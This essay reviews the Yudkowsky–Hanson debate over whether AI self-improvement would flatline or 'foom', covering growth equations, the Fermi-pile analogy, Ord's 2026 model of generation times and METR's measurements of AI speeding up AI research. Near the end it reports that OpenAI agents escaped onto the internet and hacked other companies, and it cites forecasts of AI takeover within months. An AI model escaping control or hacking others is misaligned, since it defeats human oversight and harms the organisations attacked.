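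Yudkowsky admits that this is reasoning by analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions, and that he chose the analogies partly because of other beliefs he had not yet explained. He also says a weak AI would achieve nothing by trying to improve itself, just as a chimpanzee could not rewrite its own brain. To succeed, the AI has to understand its source code and its design as an optimizer. He gives no way to tell beforehand when an AI has reached that point, so no one can predict from the argument alone when the explosion will happen.

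### The appeal to human evolution

Yudkowsky says people often ask him what would happen if each equal step of improvement required exponentially more rewriting. If each step took twice as much work as the last, for example, the twentieth would take about half a million times as much as the first. He answers that natural selection exerted roughly constant optimization power on the hominid line, the branch of apes that led to humans, and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further improvement.

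Yudkowsky's own account of human origins gives reason to doubt that selection pressure was constant. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses that an ability to model other minds led to better self-modeling and then to language. Language led to politics, which increased the selection pressure for outwitting others. Yet he says in the same post that natural selection did not speed up. He says instead that many easy improvements were available to our ancestors, and each led to the next.

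Both statements could be true. Mutations may have arisen at a steady rate while survival and mating depended increasingly on intelligence. But the answer to the objection works only if selection for intelligence stayed roughly constant. If selection grew stronger, each improvement may have become harder to find, and our ancestors may have kept improving only because the pressure increased. Yudkowsky calls his story a guess and says it is hard to tell from fossils what happened in what order. There is also no accepted scale for dividing the path from ape to human into equal steps of intelligence and checking how long each took.

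It is even less clear that the case applies to software. Part of the hominid gain came with a brain that roughly tripled in size, and an AI cannot get more chips just by rewriting its code. But evolution usually has to build a design from small changes that are each useful or at least harmless, while an engineer can change many parts at once. An engineer may therefore face less difficulty than evolution did.

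Yudkowsky asks why programs that have already improved themselves stopped improving. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code that runs faster. If its programmers run it on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. But this compiler makes the same translations as before, so running it on the source code again produces the same program. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, but it too stopped improving. Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next one. That is reasonable, but it means that human evolution can show at most that returns don't always collapse, and how fast they shrink in AI research is a separate empirical question.

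### Hanson's historical test

The original post of June 2008 was partly a reply to Hanson, who had estimated from changes in growth rates in earlier eras that the economy might double every month after the next great innovation. Yudkowsky objected to using one estimate for very different innovations. If the next one were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. But he argued that a self-improving AI that thought millions of times faster than people and had advanced nanotechnology would not be limited to doubling the economy once a month.

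Hanson answered the same day in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He said his estimate allowed for not knowing which innovation would come next, and he had never claimed that all innovations would produce the same growth. In November the two began a longer debate on Overcoming Bias about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI's book places the two June posts among the later ones and adds a transcript of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 in-person debate.

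In his June reply, Hanson reads Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth. A new dominant optimizer (natural selection, human brains with culture, or full AI) matters most. Improvements to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, matter less. Object-level inventions that lead to other inventions matter least. Hanson says Yudkowsky offers no theoretical argument for this ranking, but that it can be tested against history. If the ranking is right, natural selection and human culture should have increased growth the most, and cells, sex, writing and science much less.

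One source Hanson consulted lists five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-forming microbes (3.5 billion), single-celled organisms with a nucleus (1.8 billion), organisms that reproduce sexually (1.1 billion) and animals with many cells (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five, cells and sex, are improvements to an optimizer in Yudkowsky's sense, and none is a new optimizer. Hanson adds that the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable. A commenter disagrees, pointing out that North America's large mammals disappeared at roughly the time humans arrived.

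Hanson concedes that the fossil record is poor and says only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking. The list is a particularly weak test of the claim about natural selection. Some form of selection was presumably at work before the first cells, so there is no earlier growth rate to compare it with.

Human history provides better evidence. Hanson says that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's theory implies that the first change should be by far the largest. He also doubts the theory's suggestion that writing led to farming and science led to industry. Writing and farming appeared at roughly the same time, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thinks it more likely that people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had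 appeared in many times and places before industry without being especially useful. Hanson guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

Hanson accepts that, other things being equal, changes to the optimizer are probably more powerful than other innovations. But if the connection between changing the optimizer and the power of an innovation is weaker than Yudkowsky thinks, an AI's freedom to change itself may not matter so much. The AI could have full access to its own design and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky's remark about the weak AI is similar, but Hanson doesn't assume that a highly intelligent system would have the wisdom it needed.

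### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky first replied that Hanson was reading too much into his post, and that farming had not crossed his mind as a major innovation. He agreed that writing did not cause farming. In his view, farming produced many more people, who were perhaps slightly worse thinkers because they ate badly. Farming later produced surpluses, which tax collectors took, and this made governments, cities and specialized professions possible. City dwellers then invented writing.

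*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives a slightly different version, in which farming led to regular trade and trade led to records of debts. Yudkowsky doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing existed. He suspects that specialization mattered more, because one person could now spend a whole life on a subject that a hundred farmers had only occasionally thought about.

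Hanson asked in return why anyone should worry that a future change to the optimizer would speed things up, if such changes had not caused past speedups. The question is fair because Yudkowsky had written that after changes like sex and science "everything proceeds faster from there".

Yudkowsky gave a longer answer in *Observing Optimization*, a post of 21 November 2008 in his collection with Hanson. He argues that population and production are poor measures of how fast optimization is going. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. It replaces the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land now supports fewer wolves. A better weapon may also reduce the human population. To see whether sex sped up evolution, he would look at how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change.

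Biologists have had the same trouble measuring progress. Yudkowsky cites George Williams, who questioned in 1966 whether life had become more advanced over time. The liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, has a far more complex life cycle than a frog, passing through a long series of forms in water, snails and sheep. Yudkowsky expects that sex sped up evolution and increased how much genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations, but he won't say whether it should have led to more species or fewer.

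Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to history, he had better have other data to support them. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence he needed depended on what he was trying to predict. Forecasting a doubling time would require a close fit to past data, but he wanted to know only whether the growth curves would fall into the narrow range that allows a smooth, gradual takeoff.

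Yudkowsky is right that Hanson's figures describe growth without explaining it, so they can't rule out a hidden change in the optimizer. But if history can't provide evidence against his theory, it can't do much to support it either. He also needed to show that the range for a gradual takeoff really is narrow.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a Chicago squash court. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and k is the average number they split. If k is below 1, the reaction levels off, and if it is above 1, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. When the team pulled the last control rod out far enough, k rose to 1.0006. The neutron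 intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level.

Yudkowsky calls the analogy to Fermi's nuclear pile inexact because an AI can't make the same improvement to the same code twice and must invent a new one each time. A commenter said the story didn't contradict anything Hanson believed. Fermi had also used a precise model to predict which layer would make the pile critical, and Yudkowsky had no such model for AI.

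### Would one project pull ahead?

In his June reply, Hanson also complained that the theory didn't cover "transition inequality", or how far those who begin a new era get ahead of everyone else. Even if AI made the whole world economy grow much faster, it wouldn't follow that one AI or its owner would take control. Yudkowsky had said in his post that this was a separate topic.

Hanson opened the longer debate with this issue in November. He imagined UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive,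 even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also argued that knowledge now spreads more easily. The ancestors of present life seem to have eliminated every rival, but the winners in farming and industry were much less dominant, mainly because others could copy them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's case differed from the rise of human brains in how quickly a competitor could use its output in its own further work. Hanson was unsure what Yudkowsky meant and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human toolmakers do.

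The distinction makes sense on Yudkowsky's theory, because Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged. But it is only a reason to expect faster improvement, not a reason to think competitors couldn't copy the improvements.

### Later verdicts

Yudkowsky claims that his side of the debate matched later events better than Hanson's did. A single language model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions, which supports his claim. He has also said that deep learning, the method behind these models, scaled and generalized faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. Hanson had titled one of his posts "I Heart Cyc", after a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

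Ben Garfinkel disagrees in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), though he admits deliberately picking Yudkowsky's less successful predictions. He recalls that Yudkowsky expected a small team to have some deep insights and write an AI in a basement. The AI would need little computing power and would reprogram itself. Hanson had said that Yudkowsky underrated both computing power and "content", or data, and Garfinkel notes that AI progress has since depended on huge amounts of both. Garfinkel doesn't claim that Hanson foresaw deep learning.

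Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky had weak reasons for suggesting that an AI with nanotechnology might raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, and that a small difference in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Neither fact shows that a few programmers could find the right design or run it on a small computer.

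The generality of language models supports Yudkowsky's view that one design can handle many fields, while the computing power and data they require support Hanson. Neither fact settles whether self-improvement will eventually lead to runaway growth in intelligence.

Hanson held to his position in Richard Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), where he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 percent. He said that corporations are already more capable than any individual and improve themselves, but slowly. He argued that people already invest wherever improvement is easiest, so anyone who expects one system to outgrow the rest of the world must explain what would suddenly make improvement so much easier. He also said that nearly all useful computer systems were specialized tools rather than general agents with goals.

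In a September 2026 post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recall that agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet earlier that year and hacked other companies. These events count against Hanson's picture of AI as specialized tools, but they don't show that AI agents can improve themselves.

Opinion has also moved toward a fast takeoff. Noah Smith, introducing Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), describes belief in a fast takeoff, or "FOOM", as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, though Naam is skeptical. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who long disagreed with Yudkowsky and argued that takeoff would be more gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants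 developers to pause. His forecast is now closer to Yudkowsky's on speed, but it concerns AI systems built by large companies with enormous computing budgets, not by a small team in a basement.

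## When self-improvement would speed up and when it would stall

Yudkowsky argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008) that if a process that is good at developing other processes starts working on itself, it should either flatline or go FOOM. By flatlining he meant that its improvements soon run out, and by a FOOM he meant a rise that takes hours or weeks rather than years or decades. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

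While the optimizer itself stayed the same, natural selection improved brains at a roughly steady or slightly rising rate, and human brains then produced technology at a roughly exponential rate. Yudkowsky argues that if the output also begins to improve the optimizer, progress would stay slow and smooth only if returns diminished in exactly the right way.

A commenter asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff of six months when he also said that nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Astronomers who don't know an asteroid's exact path can still work out how small a region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought the speeds that people would find manageable were a similarly small part of all possible speeds. This assumes that nothing pulls an AI's speed toward the human one. The commenter suggested that human involvement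 might do so, since people do all the early work on the AI and it would need the human economy to build its parts for some time afterwards.

### Output that sets its own rate

A few days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to explain what he meant by recursion with an example about investing. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His income rises once and then stays the same. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvested four fifths of the interest, his savings would grow by 4 percent a year, and each year's increase would be larger than the last.

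Yudkowsky gave the general rule in a comment. Suppose y is the total produced so far, and y = F(t) describes how it grows with time t while something outside the process does the producing. Adding recursion means replacing this with

dy/dt = F(y)

so that the rate of production depends on how much there already is. A steady salary, y = At, becomes dy/dt = Ay, which is compound interest.

Yudkowsky conceded that the new equation doesn't always explode. He told Hanson that if F is flat or bounded, the process can be stuck for a billion years, and that this is why self-optimizing compilers get a single gain and don't go FOOM. Hanson thought the model left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models, and that it was an open question which AIs would follow it.

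People had objected that computers already improve themselves, since chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered with a test of whether a process speeds up when it is suddenly given its own product. He imagined handing Intel's engineers computers from 2018, ten years ahead, in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the technology. He guessed that the doubling time of computing power would fall from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, and that computers from 1998 would raise it to about nineteen. He invited anyone from Intel to correct him. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought Intel would use more of the old machines, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

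He then supposed that the engineers were simulated minds running on the chips they designed. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months of outside time, and the one after that takes four and a half. The intervals 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … add up to 36 months, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model. If these engineers received chips six doublings ahead, their research would go 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky did not consider this scenario realistic and expected physical limits to interrupt it.

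### What the exponent decides

One can try the rule on simple curves. If F(t) = tʳ, where r is a fixed number, the recursive version is dA/dt = Aʳ, with A standing for the AI's ability. Economists use the same equation for growth that feeds on itself. If A starts at 1, the results are:

| r | A at time 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite, reached exactly at time 10 |
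| 2 | infinite, reached at time 1 |

When r = 1, A grows exponentially, like the distance covered by the wheelbarrow whose speed always equals its distance from the start. When r is between 0 and 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and A passes every finite value before a certain moment, where its curve has a vertical asymptote.

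The table gives Yudkowsky some support, since moving r from 0.9 to 1.1 turns a thousandfold gain into an infinite one. But at r = 1/2, ability grows roughly as the square of time, which is neither a flatline nor a FOOM, and other values between 0 and 1 give similar results. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that with less than proportional returns, the recursive process would be slower than the original. But for r = 1/2, his formula makes the recursive process faster, since the original curve, √t, has reached only 3.2 at time 10.

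The speed also depends on the unit of time. As another commenter pointed out, compound growth follows dy/dt = my for any value of m, and no special value divides slow growth from fast. Savings that double every ten years and an AI that doubles its ability every hour follow the same equation. To show that a middling pace is unlikely, Yudkowsky would have needed to say something about m, but he didn't estimate it.

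### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much better an AI's thinking becomes when the AI uses it to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He sorted the possible answers by k, the number that Fermi had calculated for his nuclear pile.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI puts in work w and gets back only log w. With w = 100, the first return is 4.61. Reinvesting it raises the return to 4.65, and reinvesting again changes almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the world's work and growth rises smoothly, until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the AI can rewrite its software or get more computers without waiting for new chip factories,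 and there is an explosion.

Yudkowsky still defended the intelligence explosion, but he now treated these cases as points on a spectrum. He also gave an argument for the middle case, which is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades. He wanted each side to write down its return curves so that historical evidence could rule some out.

The pile also shows why k alone isn't enough to predict how fast a reaction grows. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

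### How long each round takes

The length of a round is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper that the philosopher Toby Ord published with the research group Forethought in August 2026. Ord first explains where r comes from. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and the level that technology has already reached, A:

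dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers get only 1.4 times as much done. β allows for ideas getting harder to find.

Now suppose that AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips, C, and that A measures how efficiently they use those chips. The amount of research labor is then C × A. Substituting this for L makes the total exponent of A

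r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labor from each improvement more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one. With λ at 0.6, for example, r is 1.2 if β is 0.4, and 0.8 if β is 0.8. The AIs in this model become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but not more intelligent. Ord therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound.

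Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, although this can't happen in the equation with a fixed r. If dA/dt = A log A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every time. Starting from 2, it reaches 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3.

Few continuous equations behave like this, but it is normal when improvement happens in rounds. An AI's successor cannot contribute until someone has designed and trained it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous version has r = 2 and would become infinite at time 1. But if rounds cannot be shorter than some fixed length, only a finite number can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A has no asymptote.

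An asymptote requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough that the sum of all the generations stays finite. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would all fit into one year, and adding 1 to A in each round would take it past every limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their sum grows without limit. The simulated engineers reach infinity because their rounds keep halving. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, had described a similar series in 1985, in which the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year and so on, so the series ends after four years.

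Ord thinks real rounds are very unlikely to shrink like this. Developing a successor to today's chipmaking machines may take decades, and improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. An AI can revise the software around its model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out soon if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth will begin at the exponential rate of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

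On this account, self-improvement can proceed at a pace between a flatline and a FOOM without a finely tuned law of diminishing returns. If the shortest useful round takes three months and doubles an AI's ability, ability grows sixteenfold a year, and people have four chances a year to notice and intervene. A FOOM within hours or weeks would need far shorter rounds or an enormous gain in a single round, which Ord's mathematics doesn't rule out. Slower growth could also be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

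He also warns that nobody can tell from limited data whether growth is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third will never reach one if the pattern continues, though it may seem to be heading there.

### AI research in 2026

AI already does some of the work of AI research. Ord cites an AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks. He notes that AI now also helps write the code for new AI systems.

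In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured time horizons for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is harder to apply where success is slow or difficult to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Ord thinks the time horizon is probably the wrong measure for detecting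 an intelligence explosion, because even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

Asking whether research itself has sped up is more informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated this inside one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

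If METR is right, AI research depends on its own products much more, by Yudkowsky's test, than he expected Intel to. If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling in research speed, taking the models away would slow progress by at least a quarter. Yudkowsky guessed that having to use ten-year-old computers would slow Intel by about a twentieth. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

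The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI agents caused the speedup in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Agents were not yet good enough to explain that speedup, and Anthropic's may be the same one arriving later. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that an acceleration coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, although one of its four measures, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has had one large gain rather than a series of gains that build on each other.

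A similar dispute concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks people mostly caused the speedup. On gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with computing power to spare.

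In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve. He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The late arrival of reasoning models therefore can't directly explain a faster fall in loss.

Even if AI did cause the speedup, a lack of computing power could limit it. Ord's model keeps the stock of chips fixed, but researchers also need chips to run experiments that test new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assesses each link in the feedback loop and is now much more confident that better models supply more research labor. That labor seems to have doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power preventing it. This counts against the strictest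 views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still come later. He also thinks a given amount of research improves models slightly more than he had believed. He expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but says whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Even if it didn't, he expects progress to become two or three times as fast, which he thinks society can't handle.

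### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a program that finds a better way to store and retrieve memories and rewrites its own code to use it. He expected the real "FOOM", or runaway self-improvement, once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it. A commenter objected that the code would probably be small and already efficient, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connections, whose complexity might grow faster than the AI's ability to understand them.

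That description fits today's language models fairly well. Today's agents help by writing code and running experiments for the people building the next model. The company must then train that model, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. Agents can shorten the preparation, but they can't use the new model until it has been trained.

This is still recursive self-improvement, a term Ord applies even when people do almost all the work. But each round takes months and uses both people and large amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky's forecast of hours or weeks was for an AI that could change its own thinking directly. If AIs took over all the human work, the training runs would remain, though AIs might find ways to shorten them or to improve a model without starting again. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without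 human oversight because they are still unsure how to align AI.
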